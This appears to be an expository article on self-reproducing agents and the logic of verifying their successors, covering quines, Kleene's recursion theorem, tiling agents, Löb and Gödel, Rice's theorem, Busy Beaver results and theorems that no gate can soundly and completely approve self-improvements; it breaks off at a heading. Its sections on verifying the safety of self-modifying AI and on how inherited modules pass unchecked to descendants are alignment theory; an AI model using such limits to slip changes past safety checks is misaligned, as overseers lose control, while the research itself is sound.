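# Self-reproducing agents and the problem of verifying their successors

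## What is a self-reproducing agent, and what makes a successor reliable?

A self-reproducing agent is a computer program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can build another such program, called its successor. A successor may be an exact copy, a slightly modified copy, or a new design that pursues the same goal by better means, and it may build successors of its own. Before the first agent starts this process, it needs reason to believe that its successor and all later descendants will still do what they should. This problem belongs to mathematical logic and to agent foundations, the branch of research that studies goal-directed systems through idealised mathematical models. Two theorems make it hard. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, how that program behaves, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent reasoner cannot prove in general that whatever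 it proves is true.

### Programs that hold their own text

A program is data like any other, so one program can read, copy, alter or run the text of another. Logicians have represented programs as whole numbers, sets of machine instructions and nested lists. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, treats these as the same idea, that every program can itself be an input to a program.

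It is less obvious that a program can produce its own text without opening the file that stores it. A print command that contained the whole program would have to contain itself, in quotation marks, and so on without end. The following line of Python gets round the regress:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a template under the name c. The second half inserts the template into itself and prints the result. Python puts the template in quotation marks at %r and prints the doubled percent sign as a single one. The output matches the line above character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who studied indirect self-reference. The template both sets the form of the output and supplies the text inserted at %r.

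Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, before there were computers to run it on, that this works for far more than printing. Take any program p that expects two inputs. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a program p\* that expects one input and behaves exactly as p would behave if its first input were the text of p\*. Writing ⟦p⟧ for the function that p computes, the theorem reads:

for every program p there is a program p\* such that, for every input d, ⟦p\*⟧(d) = ⟦p⟧(p\*, d).

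If p prints its first input and ignores the second, p\* is a quine. If p outputs 1 when its two inputs match and 0 when they differ, p\* outputs 1 only when given its own text.

The proof, as Jones gives it, uses a specialiser, a routine s that takes a two-input program and a value and returns the one-input program in which that value already fills the first slot. The first step is to build a program r which, on inputs q and d, computes s(q, q) and then runs p on that result and d. The second step is to set p\* = s(r, r). Running p\* on d then amounts to running r on r and d, which amounts to running p on s(r, r) and d, and s(r, r) is p\* itself. Jones also describes an experimental language that makes this construction unnecessary, because it has a special constant whose value is the text of the running program. A factorial program built by Kleene's method took exponential time, because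 an interpreter ended up interpreting itself many levels deep, while the version with the constant took linear time.

A close relative of the theorem applies to self-improvement. Let f be any mechanical rule that turns program texts into program texts. Then some program e behaves the same before and after the rule rewrites it, or ⟦e⟧ = ⟦f(e)⟧. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) states that every such transformation "has a semantic fixed point". No rewriting rule can therefore improve the behaviour of every program. But e need not be a program anyone would want to run, so the theorem still allows rules that improve the programs people care about.

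### Von Neumann's machines

John von Neumann reached the same design in the 1940s from the side of engineering. He wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself, when ordinary manufacture seems to run downhill from complicated factories to simpler products. Sayama, in *On Self-Replication and the Halting Problem*, sets out the parts of his answer. A constructor A reads an instruction tape and builds whatever the tape describes. A copier B duplicates the tape. A controller C hands the tape first to A and then to B, attaches the fresh tape to the new machine and releases the pair. Write I(X) for the tape that describes X, and feed the machine its own description:

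The agent (A + B + C) + I(A + B + C) becomes two copies of itself.

The tape describes the machine but not itself, so the design avoids the regress. The constructor interprets the tape, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, just as the quine uses its template twice. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point out that von Neumann separated these two uses of a description before biologists knew the structure of DNA. They also show that, contrary to a common assumption, a physical medium that can carry out any computation need not support machines that reproduce, even though every general-purpose programming language admits quines. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional grid of cells in which a universal computer can run, but any computing element halts as soon as it enters territory that another has marked. This limitation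 matters little for agents that are programs on ordinary computers, because they can copy files.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote von Neumann's remark that there is "a minimum number of parts below which complication is degenerative", so that each machine builds something simpler than itself. Above that number, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so, but those offspring aren't necessarily any good. Zhang and colleagues explain that if an engineer adds a further module D to the machine and a description of D to the tape, every descendant inherits D. Random damage to the part of the tape that describes A, B or C tends to leave a sterile machine, while a change confined to D is passed on to descendants. The machine reproduces equally well whether D is useful or harmful.

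### Successors, self-modification and tiling

An agent can copy itself, but knowing what the copy will do is difficult. An exact copy gives the same outputs as the original on the same inputs, but it runs later and elsewhere, and receives inputs that the original never did. If the original does not know how it would behave on those inputs, it does not know how the copy will behave either. Usually, though, an agent wants a successor that is faster, better informed, or suited to a different job, so the successor's program also differs from its own.

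An agent that rewrites its own program raises the same problem as one that builds a separate successor, because it also builds a successor and starts it, then stops running. Writers on the subject therefore use "predecessor" and "successor" in both cases, and often mean a single agent before and after a rewrite. The only difference is that after a rewrite, no predecessor remains to notice a mistake.

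An agent design tiles if agents of that design approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, as identical tiles cover a floor. On LessWrong, a web forum where the idea is often discussed, the word describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. The later Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* shifts the emphasis from designs to properties, and says that a set of properties tiles if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. This definition is useful when the successor is supposed to differ from its parent in most respects and keep only a few properties, such as its goal or its safeguards.

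### The chocolate problem

A toy problem from 2017, stated in the forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, strips all this down to two questions. A program X receives one of them as input:

1. Would you like some chocolate?
2. Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

The right answer to the first question is yes. X is a winner if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser. Answering yes to chocolate stands in for whatever the agent ought to do, and its only advantage as an example is that nobody can dispute whether a program did it.

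The post also defines losing by the number of steps before a failure. A program loses in one step if it answers no to chocolate itself, and in two steps if it accepts some program that answers no. Each step is a generation, not a unit of running time, though at least one early reader confused the two. A winner is a program that does not lose in any number of steps.

Consider a family of programs that differ only in a counter. The program with counter 0 answers no to chocolate. Every other program answers yes and accepts exactly one successor, the program whose counter is lower by one. If the counter starts at 1,000, a thousand generations give the right answer and the next gives the wrong one. The first program is still a loser, but asking it or its successor about chocolate wouldn't reveal this, and neither would following the chain for 999 generations. Reliability in this sense is a property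 of the whole chain. X is a winner exactly when it answers yes to chocolate and accepts only winners. X therefore has to judge how Y judges successors as well as Y's answer about chocolate, and how Y judges depends on how Z judges.

A program can win easily by answering yes to chocolate and rejecting every successor, which is safe but defeats the purpose. Another winning program answers yes to chocolate and accepts Y only if Y has the same source code as X. It needs its own source code for the comparison, which Kleene's theorem provides. This is the self-recognising program from Jones's list with a yes to chocolate added. It also tiles, since it accepts its exact copy and nothing else. But it rejects even a copy with a renamed variable or a corrected spelling in a comment, so an agent with this rule can reproduce forever but never improve.

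Tiling and winning are separate properties. A program that answers no to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself tiles perfectly but loses in one step. The program that refuses all successors wins but does not tile. Researchers who study tiling agents look for a design that does both and still accepts successors that differ from it in harmless ways.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

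Even in the toy problem, X cannot check Y by working out in advance everything that Y will do, because someone can offer Y any of infinitely many programs and X cannot go through them all. Outside the toy problem, this approach also fails because a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* traces this second reason to an observation associated with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

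Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have predicted its moves, but they were right to expect it to play well. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains that they could expect this because they knew how the machine searched through possible continuations of the game, which led them to conclude that it was "trying to win" and reasoning effectively to that end. As a chess program gets stronger, its makers become more confident of the result, even though they are less able to predict its next move.

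A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person with enough paper could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand and so predict every move. This is correct, and it shows that the principle concerns agents with limited time. The objection does little to weaken the conclusion for successors, because an agent that had time to do all of its successor's calculations before approving it would have little use for the successor.

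It follows that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its individual actions. This is the Vingean principle, stated as a requirement on agents. In the formal work, the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, that is, in statements about all or some of its actions, and never as a list. For example, "Every program that Y accepts is a winner" is permitted. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced a paper by its researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about smarter future versions of itself.

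### Theories, proofs and Gödel's second theorem

General statements of this kind call for general reasoning, and proof is its strictest form. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* defines a theory as a set of sentences closed under logical consequence, which means the set contains every sentence that follows from its members. The theories that matter here start from axioms that a program can recognise. A proof is then a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check whether a given text is a proof. The notation T ⊢ φ means that the theory T proves the statement φ.

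The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA has a handful of axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. PA can also express claims about programs, because a program's text can be coded as a number and each step of its run as a calculation on numbers. "Program Y answers yes to chocolate" then becomes a statement of arithmetic that PA may be able to prove.

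A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its proofs carry no information. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Proofs are finite texts, so they also have code numbers. Inside a theory, □φ is the statement that a proof of φ in that theory exists, or in arithmetical terms that some number codes such a proof. It is easy to confuse □φ with φ, but □φ is about what the theory proves, whereas φ can be about something else. If ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, then a theory expresses its own consistency as ¬□⊥, "there is no proof of 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove ¬□⊥. The theorem gives an example of a consistent but unsound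 theory, namely PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent because a contradiction in it would give PA a proof of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out, but it is unsound because the added axiom is false.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the second theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself, and many theories can be conclusively shown to be consistent by other means. Set theory, for instance, proves that PA is consistent, but not that set theory itself is. The limit matters for an agent that hands over to a successor with the same axioms, because the agent is relying on the theory it reasons in. To act on the successor's proofs, it would like to know that whatever the theory proves is true, which in symbols is □φ → φ for each statement φ. When φ is ⊥, that formula is equivalent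 to ¬□⊥, so by Gödel's theorem the theory cannot prove it. Löb's theorem shows that the theory also cannot prove the formula for any other φ that it does not already prove.

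## Why can no program check every program?

No program can read a proposed successor's text and always report, correctly and in finite time, how that successor would behave. An agent with such a program would have less need of proofs. The argument first shows that one question about behaviour, whether a program ever finishes, cannot be decided for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every other question about behaviour.

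### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it eventually stops. The halting problem is to decide, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. A program decides a question only if it gives the right answer in finite time for every input, so a program that is only usually right, or sometimes never answers, does not decide the question.

Suppose someone has written such a program and named it `halts`. Then anyone can write this one:

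```
def D(q):
    if halts(q, q):
        while True: pass
```

D takes the text of a program q and uses `halts` to check whether q halts when given its own text as input. If q halts, D loops forever. If q doesn't halt, D halts immediately.

If D halts when run on its own text, then `halts` must have returned yes, which sent D into the endless loop, so D does not halt. If D does not halt, then `halts` must have returned no, which made D stop at once. Both cases are contradictory. The only doubtful part of D is `halts`, so `halts` does not exist.

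Some ordinary programs are hard to check too, not just oddities like D that depend on feeding a program to itself. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A simple program can test the even numbers one after another and halt if it finds an exception. A Turing machine, which is a minimal model of a computer, needs only 25 states to do this. Its head moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a table fixes what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A general halting checker would settle the conjecture by inspecting those 25 states, without using any number theory.

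### Rice's theorem

Whether a program halts is seldom what an agent most wants to know about a successor. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his doctoral dissertation of 1951 that the other questions are no easier. His theorem concerns properties that meet two conditions:

1. The property is semantic. If ⟦p⟧ = ⟦q⟧, so that p and q give the same output on every input and run forever on the same inputs, then either both programs have the property or neither does.
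2. The property is non-trivial. At least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

Rice's theorem states that no program decides, for every program p, whether p has such a property.

The proof turns any checker for the property into a checker for halting. Call programs with the property safe, and suppose that a program `is_safe` decides safety. Take a machine M and an input x, and suppose we want to know whether M halts on x. Assume for now that a program which never halts on any input counts as unsafe. Safety is non-trivial, so some safe program S exists. Write a new program T:

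```
def T(d):
    M(x)
    return S(d)
```

On any input d, T first runs M on x, discards the result, and then does whatever S would do with d. If M halts on x, T gives the same outputs as S, only later, so T is safe. If M does not halt on x, T never reaches its second line and gives no output on any input, so T is unsafe. T is therefore safe exactly when M halts on x, so writing the text of T and applying `is_safe` to it would decide the halting problem. This procedure would always halt, because it never runs T and `is_safe` is supposed to halt on every input. No program can decide the halting problem, so `is_safe` does not exist.

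Under many definitions of safety, it is wrong to assume that a program that never halts is unsafe. If "safe" means "never outputs the command to open the valve", a program that runs forever in silence is safe. The proof then needs an unsafe program U in place of S, so that T runs M on x and afterwards behaves like U. If M halts on x, T is unsafe, and if M does not halt, T is as safe as any silent program. The checker again decides halting, with its answers reversed. Every semantic property either holds of the silent program or fails of it, so the two versions of the argument cover all such properties. Kleene's recursion theorem gives a shorter proof, using a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

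The reduction makes it hard to dismiss the theorem as applying only to unusual cases, because T does not refer to itself. Like much normal software, T makes a preliminary calculation and then does its main task. The difficulty is knowing whether the preliminary calculation ends.

### Behaviour and text

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes. Many properties of a program's text are easy to decide. A text editor can check whether a program contains an if-statement, is shorter than a thousand characters, or matches another program letter for letter. These properties are not semantic, because adding a useless if-statement or a long comment can change them without changing any of the program's outputs. The self-recognising program in the chocolate problem relies on being able to check whether Y has the same text as itself, which is always possible, although no program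 can tell in general whether Y computes the same function.

Semantic properties include halting on input 0, squaring every input, agreeing with some fixed program on every input, and answering yes to the chocolate question. Being a winner is also a semantic property. This is less obvious because its definition mentions successors, but two programs with the same outputs give the same answer to the chocolate question and accept the same successors, so either both are winners or neither is. The property is also non-trivial, since some programs are winners and others are losers. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly sort every program into winners and losers.

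Some properties fall outside both groups. Whether a program halts on input 0 within a thousand steps depends partly on how it runs, since a slower program for the same function may fail where the original passes. The property is therefore not semantic, so Rice's theorem does not cover it, and anyone can decide it by running the program for a thousand steps. Limits on time and memory are generally much easier to check than limits on behaviour.

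### Checks that work in one direction

Running a program on input x can confirm that it halts, but can't show that it never will, because after any number of steps it might still halt later. Halting is therefore what logicians call a semi-decidable property, meaning that some procedure answers yes, after a finite time, for exactly the programs that have it.

With prohibitions, by contrast, a tester can catch every program that breaks the rule but can never finish clearing one that obeys it. Suppose the rule is that a program must never output the valve command on any input. The tester runs the program for one step on input 0, then for two steps each on inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps each on inputs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. This search eventually reaches every step on every input, so it will find a violation if one exists and will run forever if none does.

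A property that is checkable in both directions is decidable, because one can run both checks side by side until one of them stops. So an undecidable property lacks at least one of the two, and some lack both:

| Property | Can a procedure confirm it whenever it holds? | Can a procedure refute it whenever it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps | yes | yes |
| Halts on input 0 | yes | no |
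| Answers yes to chocolate | yes | no |
| Never outputs the valve command | no | yes |
| Halts on every input | no | no |
| Is a winner | no | no |

A program can fail by never answering, and no procedure catches every failure of that kind. The chocolate row is therefore correct, though it may look wrong because a program that answers "no" refutes itself.

### What the Rice–Shapiro theorem adds

Rice's theorem rules out deciding a semantic property but does not show which ones a procedure can at least confirm. The Rice–Shapiro theorem largely answers this. A program's behaviour here means the list of its inputs with their outputs, possibly infinite and possibly with gaps where the program never halts. If a semantic property is semi-decidable, then a behaviour has the property exactly when some finite part of that list already has it. Any confirmation therefore rests on finitely many inputs,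 and whatever the program does on the remaining inputs cannot undo it.

Both halves of the theorem follow from the halting problem. Suppose that a behaviour f has the property but no finite part of it does. Given M and x, we can build a program that on input d runs M on x for d steps. If M has halted by then, the program loops forever, and otherwise it returns f(d). If M never halts, the program computes all of f and has the property. If M halts after k steps, the program returns values only for inputs below k, so it computes a finite part of f and lacks the property. A procedure that confirmed the property would therefore confirm that M never halts. Running M confirms that it halts if it does, so the two together would decide halting.

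For the other half, suppose that a finite part g has the property but the full behaviour f lacks it. A program can look up its input in the finite table g while running M on x, and start computing f if M halts. This program computes g if M never halts and f if M halts, so the same contradiction follows.

The last two rows of the table now have short proofs. No general procedure can confirm that a program halts on every input, because no finite part of a program's behaviour covers every input. Nor can a general procedure confirm that a program fails to halt on some input, because a program that halts on only finitely many inputs has this failure, but extending its behaviour to the remaining inputs removes it.

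Likewise, no procedure can confirm winners in general, because no finite set of answers guarantees a win. A program that says yes to chocolate and gives no answer about any successor wins, because it accepts none. If it also accepts a loser, it loses. No procedure can confirm losers in general either, because a program that never answers anything loses, but adding a yes to chocolate makes it a winner.

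Some properties remain undecidable even among programs known to halt on every input. Given a program M and an input x, let T be the program that, on input d, runs M on x for d steps and returns 1 if M has halted and 0 if it has not. T always halts, and its outputs are all 0 exactly when M runs forever on x. A checker that could decide whether the outputs of any such program are all even, or all the same, would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe, Joseph Shoenfield and, independently, Grigori Tseitin proved more generally that if a checker decides a semantic property of programs that always halt, its verdict on each program depends on finitely many of that program's outputs.

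### Where proof gets further than running, and where it stops

Reasoning can often show that a program runs forever, although running it never can. For example, `while True: pass` clearly never stops. Researchers have taken such reasoning surprisingly far with the Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state Turing machine makes on a blank tape before halting, leaving out the machines that never halt. Anyone who knew S(n) could tell whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could use this method to decide halting, but some individual values can be found.

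Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that S(5) is 47,176,870, and checked the proof with Coq (now called Rocq), a program that verifies formal proofs. There are 21^10, or about 17 trillion, possible tables for a five-state machine, and the result settles whether each one halts when started on a blank tape.

The six-state case is much harder, and as of November 2026 the value of S(6) was unknown, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, part of an online encyclopedia of small Turing machines. In June 2025 a contributor who goes by mxdys found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Someone who watched such a machine for the lifetime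 of the universe would have no reason to expect it to stop. Another six-state machine, known as Antihydra, applies simple arithmetic rules to a number over and over, and nobody can determine S(6) without solving the problem of what happens to that number.

Mathematicians may yet solve a particular case of the halting problem, but no single theory settles every case. Suppose that a sound theory, with axioms a program can recognise, could prove that each machine that never halts runs forever. Then a program could run any machine while searching through the theory's proofs, and eventually either the machine would stop or a proof that it runs forever would turn up. This procedure would decide halting for every machine, which is impossible. So for every such theory, there is a machine that runs forever but that the theory cannot prove runs forever.

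Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows how to build a machine for which ZFC cannot settle whether it halts. ZFC is the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory with the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept as a foundation for their subject. The machine goes through all proofs in ZFC and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZFC cannot then prove that the machine never halts, because that statement is equivalent to "ZFC is consistent", which a consistent ZFC cannot prove. If ZFC is also sound, it does not prove the false statement that the machine halts either, so it leaves the question open.

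*A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the first explicit example of such a machine, with 340,943 states. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in a paper with almost the same title, reduced this to 7,910. The smallest listed in early November 2026 has 215 states. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, ending ten days in which the record fell from 432 to 335, 254, 230 and then 215, partly through work with AI models.

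Much of the reduction in states came from searching for contradictions in a simpler system. In notes by Ligocki and House, two researchers on small Turing machines, House explains that the 432-state machine does not use the axiom of choice or the axiom of regularity. The axiom of regularity rules out sets that contain themselves, among other things. Any proof of a contradiction in full ZFC translates mechanically into one in the smaller system, so the machine still halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. The 230-state machine uses a theory that "looks like just one axiom schema", according to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon.

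The recent records are also more reliable than the older ones. The 7,910-state machine depends on a result of Harvey Friedman for which no proof has been published. When the record was 432 states, Ligocki warned that all the constructions could contain small bugs because nobody he knew of had formally verified them. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states come with proofs in Rocq.

Weaker theories fail on smaller machines. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer relayed news of a 192-state machine that halts exactly if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations is stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA), so an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove whether this machine halts. The result does not lower the figure for ZFC. The true thresholds may be far lower for both ZFC and PA. BusyBeaverWiki reports Aaronson's conjecture that ZFC cannot determine S(20) and PA cannot determine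 S(10).

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It does not imply that any particular program's behaviour is impossible to establish, so a given successor might still be proved correct. For any one program and property, the answer is either yes or no, so a trivial program that always prints yes or one that always prints no will be right. Undecidability arises only when one method has to handle infinitely many cases. The ZFC machine gives a stronger result about a single program, but only relative to one theory. Adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent gives an immediate proof that the machine never halts, although the enlarged theory then has an unsettled machine of its own.

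The theorem also does not establish how often a checker must fail. Every checker for a non-trivial semantic property gives a wrong answer, or none, on infinitely many programs. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could correct it with a list of exceptions, and the result would be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. The programs it fails on might all be ones that nobody would want to run, or they might include the successor an agent would most prefer to build. An agent that can choose which programs to consider also faces a different problem from a checker that must handle every program.

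The proofs above assume programs with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. A program with b bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next step, can be in at most 2^b different states. If it receives no new input while it runs and makes no random choices, each state determines the next. If it runs for 2^b steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, so it will cycle forever. A checker with enough memory to simulate the program and count its steps can therefore decide whether the program halts. It can use the same method to decide any property of the program's outputs on a finite set of inputs.

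Checking a program by going through every possible state takes too long, even when the program uses little memory. Three hundred bits, less than the memory needed to store this sentence, allow 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that simulated a billion billion steps a second would need some 6 × 10^64 years to go through them, and each further bit doubles the time. Some programs, though, can be checked with a much shorter argument. For example, a program that counts upward from zero in a 300-bit register and halts when the register is full passes through all 2^300 states. No computer will ever finish running it, but a few lines of induction prove that it halts.

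## Does that limit bind an agent that chooses its own successor?

An agent that builds a successor needs only one program it can trust, so it does not have to judge every possible program. How much this helps depends on what the agent requires of its gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. A gate is sound if it accepts only good successors, and complete if it accepts all good ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

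### A candidate that runs the gate on itself

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, proved that no gate is both sound and complete. They give a program the score 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and the score 0 otherwise. A candidate is good if it scores higher than the current agent. Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, and take any gate. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees a candidate q that has access to its own text, here named `q_text`:

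```
def q(x):
    if gate(p, q_text):
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

The gate always halts, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. In the chocolate problem, q would answer no to chocolate if the gate accepts q, and otherwise would answer yes and refuse every successor. Any gate for winners therefore accepts some loser or rejects some winner.

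Moser and colleagues remark that this theorem is "close to a restatement of Rice's theorem". For a fixed p, being better than p is a non-trivial semantic property, so no program decides it. Their proof adds a recipe that turns the text of any gate into a candidate, q, on which that gate fails. This candidate is less contrived than it may look. A successor that will build its own successors needs a gate, so most candidates worth having contain one as a subroutine. The candidate q is unusual only in that it applies the gate to itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies.

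### Searching for one good successor

An agent could search for one good candidate instead of classifying candidates. Moser and colleagues model this with a proposer, a program that lists candidates without end, and a searcher, which reads the proposer's text and must halt with either a candidate from the list or "none". The searcher is sound if every candidate it returns is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it returns a candidate whenever the list contains an improvement. Because the searcher may pass over any number of good candidates as long as it returns one, its task looks easier than deciding a property, and Rice's theorem does not directly cover it.

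Their second theorem shows that no searcher is sound and weakly complete for all proposers. The proposer that defeats a given searcher lists a candidate q once and then p forever. When q runs, it applies the searcher to the proposer's text and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't pick q, then q is an improvement, so the searcher has to return something, but the only other program on the list is p, which is not an improvement on itself.

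The agent could block the self-reference, as Moser and colleagues note, by using a proposer that does not depend on the searcher, but this would not restore the guarantee. Let the list begin with a program that runs some machine M and then outputs 1, and continue with copies of p. The first program is an improvement exactly when M halts, so a searcher that handled all such lists correctly would decide the halting problem. Still, neither theorem prevents an agent that writes its own list from leaving such programs out.

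### Random, hidden and changing gates

Adding randomness to make the gate harder to predict does not help. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every good candidate with probability at least 2/3, and accepts every bad one with probability at most 1/3. If it halts however the coins fall, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair of programs. A deterministic program can simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which cannot exist.

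Hiding the gate's text stops an outsider from writing q, but q exists anyway, so the gate still fails on it. An outsider who sees enough verdicts may also learn to predict them. A gate that remembers earlier candidates acts as an ordinary gate in any given state of its memory, so it still fails on some candidate. Dividing the work among several programs doesn't remove the limit either, because a single program can simulate the whole group.

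Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, arguing that such a gate is not a computable procedure. That premise is debatable, because if some program could reproduce the human's verdicts, the theorem would apply to the human and the gate together.

### What a gate that demands proofs misses

An agent that must give up soundness or completeness has good reason to keep soundness, because accepting a bad successor can spoil every later generation, while rejecting a good one misses an opportunity. In one sound design, the agent accepts a candidate only if it comes with a proof of improvement in a sound theory. The agent then only has to check the proof, which always takes finite time. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003 is the best-known design of this kind.

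Such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. By going through all possible proofs, a program can list every pair of current agent and candidate that the gate would accept. If the gate missed only finitely many pairs, a programmer could add them by hand, and the program would then list all real improvements. A pair is a real improvement only if the current agent scores 0, and one way to score 0 is to run forever on input 0. A program that listed all real improvements could therefore be used to confirm every case of running forever, which no program can do.

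With this score, the current agent's failure may have no proof, but the candidate's success can always be proved, because a record of the candidate halting with output 1 is a proof. With more realistic goals, the candidate's merits are also hard to prove. No procedure can confirm every winner in the chocolate problem, so by the same argument a gate that accepts only candidates proven to be winners misses infinitely many winners.

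Some of these losses do no harm. The forum post *design implement and verify* describes a program that adds two numbers *a* and *b*, but first runs some machine *T* for *a* steps and gives a wrong answer if *T* has halted. It adds correctly only if *T* runs forever, which may be impossible to prove. Nobody needs this program, because a one-line program that returns *a* + *b* does the same job.

Other losses can't be avoided by rewriting the program. Suppose a gate accepts only programs that come with a proof that they output a number on every input. A computer can list the accepted programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Let R be the program that, on input n, runs Pₙ on n and adds 1 to the result. R also outputs a number on every input, but its output on input n differs from that of Pₙ. The gate therefore rejects every program that behaves as R does, however it is written.

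*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. Because a fixed verifier has a finite description, it cannot certify every acceptable case above a certain complexity. The paper attributes this limit to universal verification and recommends certificates for individual cases, which are what a gate that requires proof would check.

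A sound gate can be useful even though it is incomplete. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), a gate for changes to the small language model GPT-2 accepted 35.2 per cent of the good changes and, given its assumptions, none of the bad ones. An agent with such a gate would reject about two in three good changes but could still improve.

### Whether safety survives the next change

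Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an agent that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. The paper models the rewrite as a rule Φ that turns the text of the current program, x, into the text of its successor, Φ(x). The successor's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of x. The rule preserves the status of x if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe.

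By the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether Φ preserves the status of x. The theorem assumes that a program that never halts on any input is unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem again. Whether Φ preserves the status of x depends only on the behaviour of x, so this property is semantic. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never halts has it and the safe program that Φ makes unsafe does not.

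Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can take a program already certified as safe and decide whether it will be safe after the next change. This does not follow from the theorem, which also covers unsafe programs that stay unsafe. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the change Φ makes it halt on input 0 at most. No algorithm can decide whether a program was safe before this change, but every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is right about all the programs that were safe.

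The conclusion is true for some other rules, though. With the same definition of safety, let Φ(x) be the program that on input d runs x on every input from 0 to d, loops forever if any output is 1, and otherwise outputs 0. If x is safe, Φ(x) is safe exactly when x never outputs 1. Predicting whether Φ(x) is safe for a safe x therefore means deciding whether a program that always halts ever outputs 1, which no algorithm can do.

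Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its lasting safety certified. A rule that adds 1 to every output is a counterexample. It changes the program's behaviour at every step, forever, but a program that halts on every input still does so after each change. An agent that chooses its own rule can choose one like this. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this when discussing safeguards, saying that restricting the agent to a small, fixed set of changes can put it outside the theorem, though the agent then gives up some self-improvement.

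### Chains of supervisors

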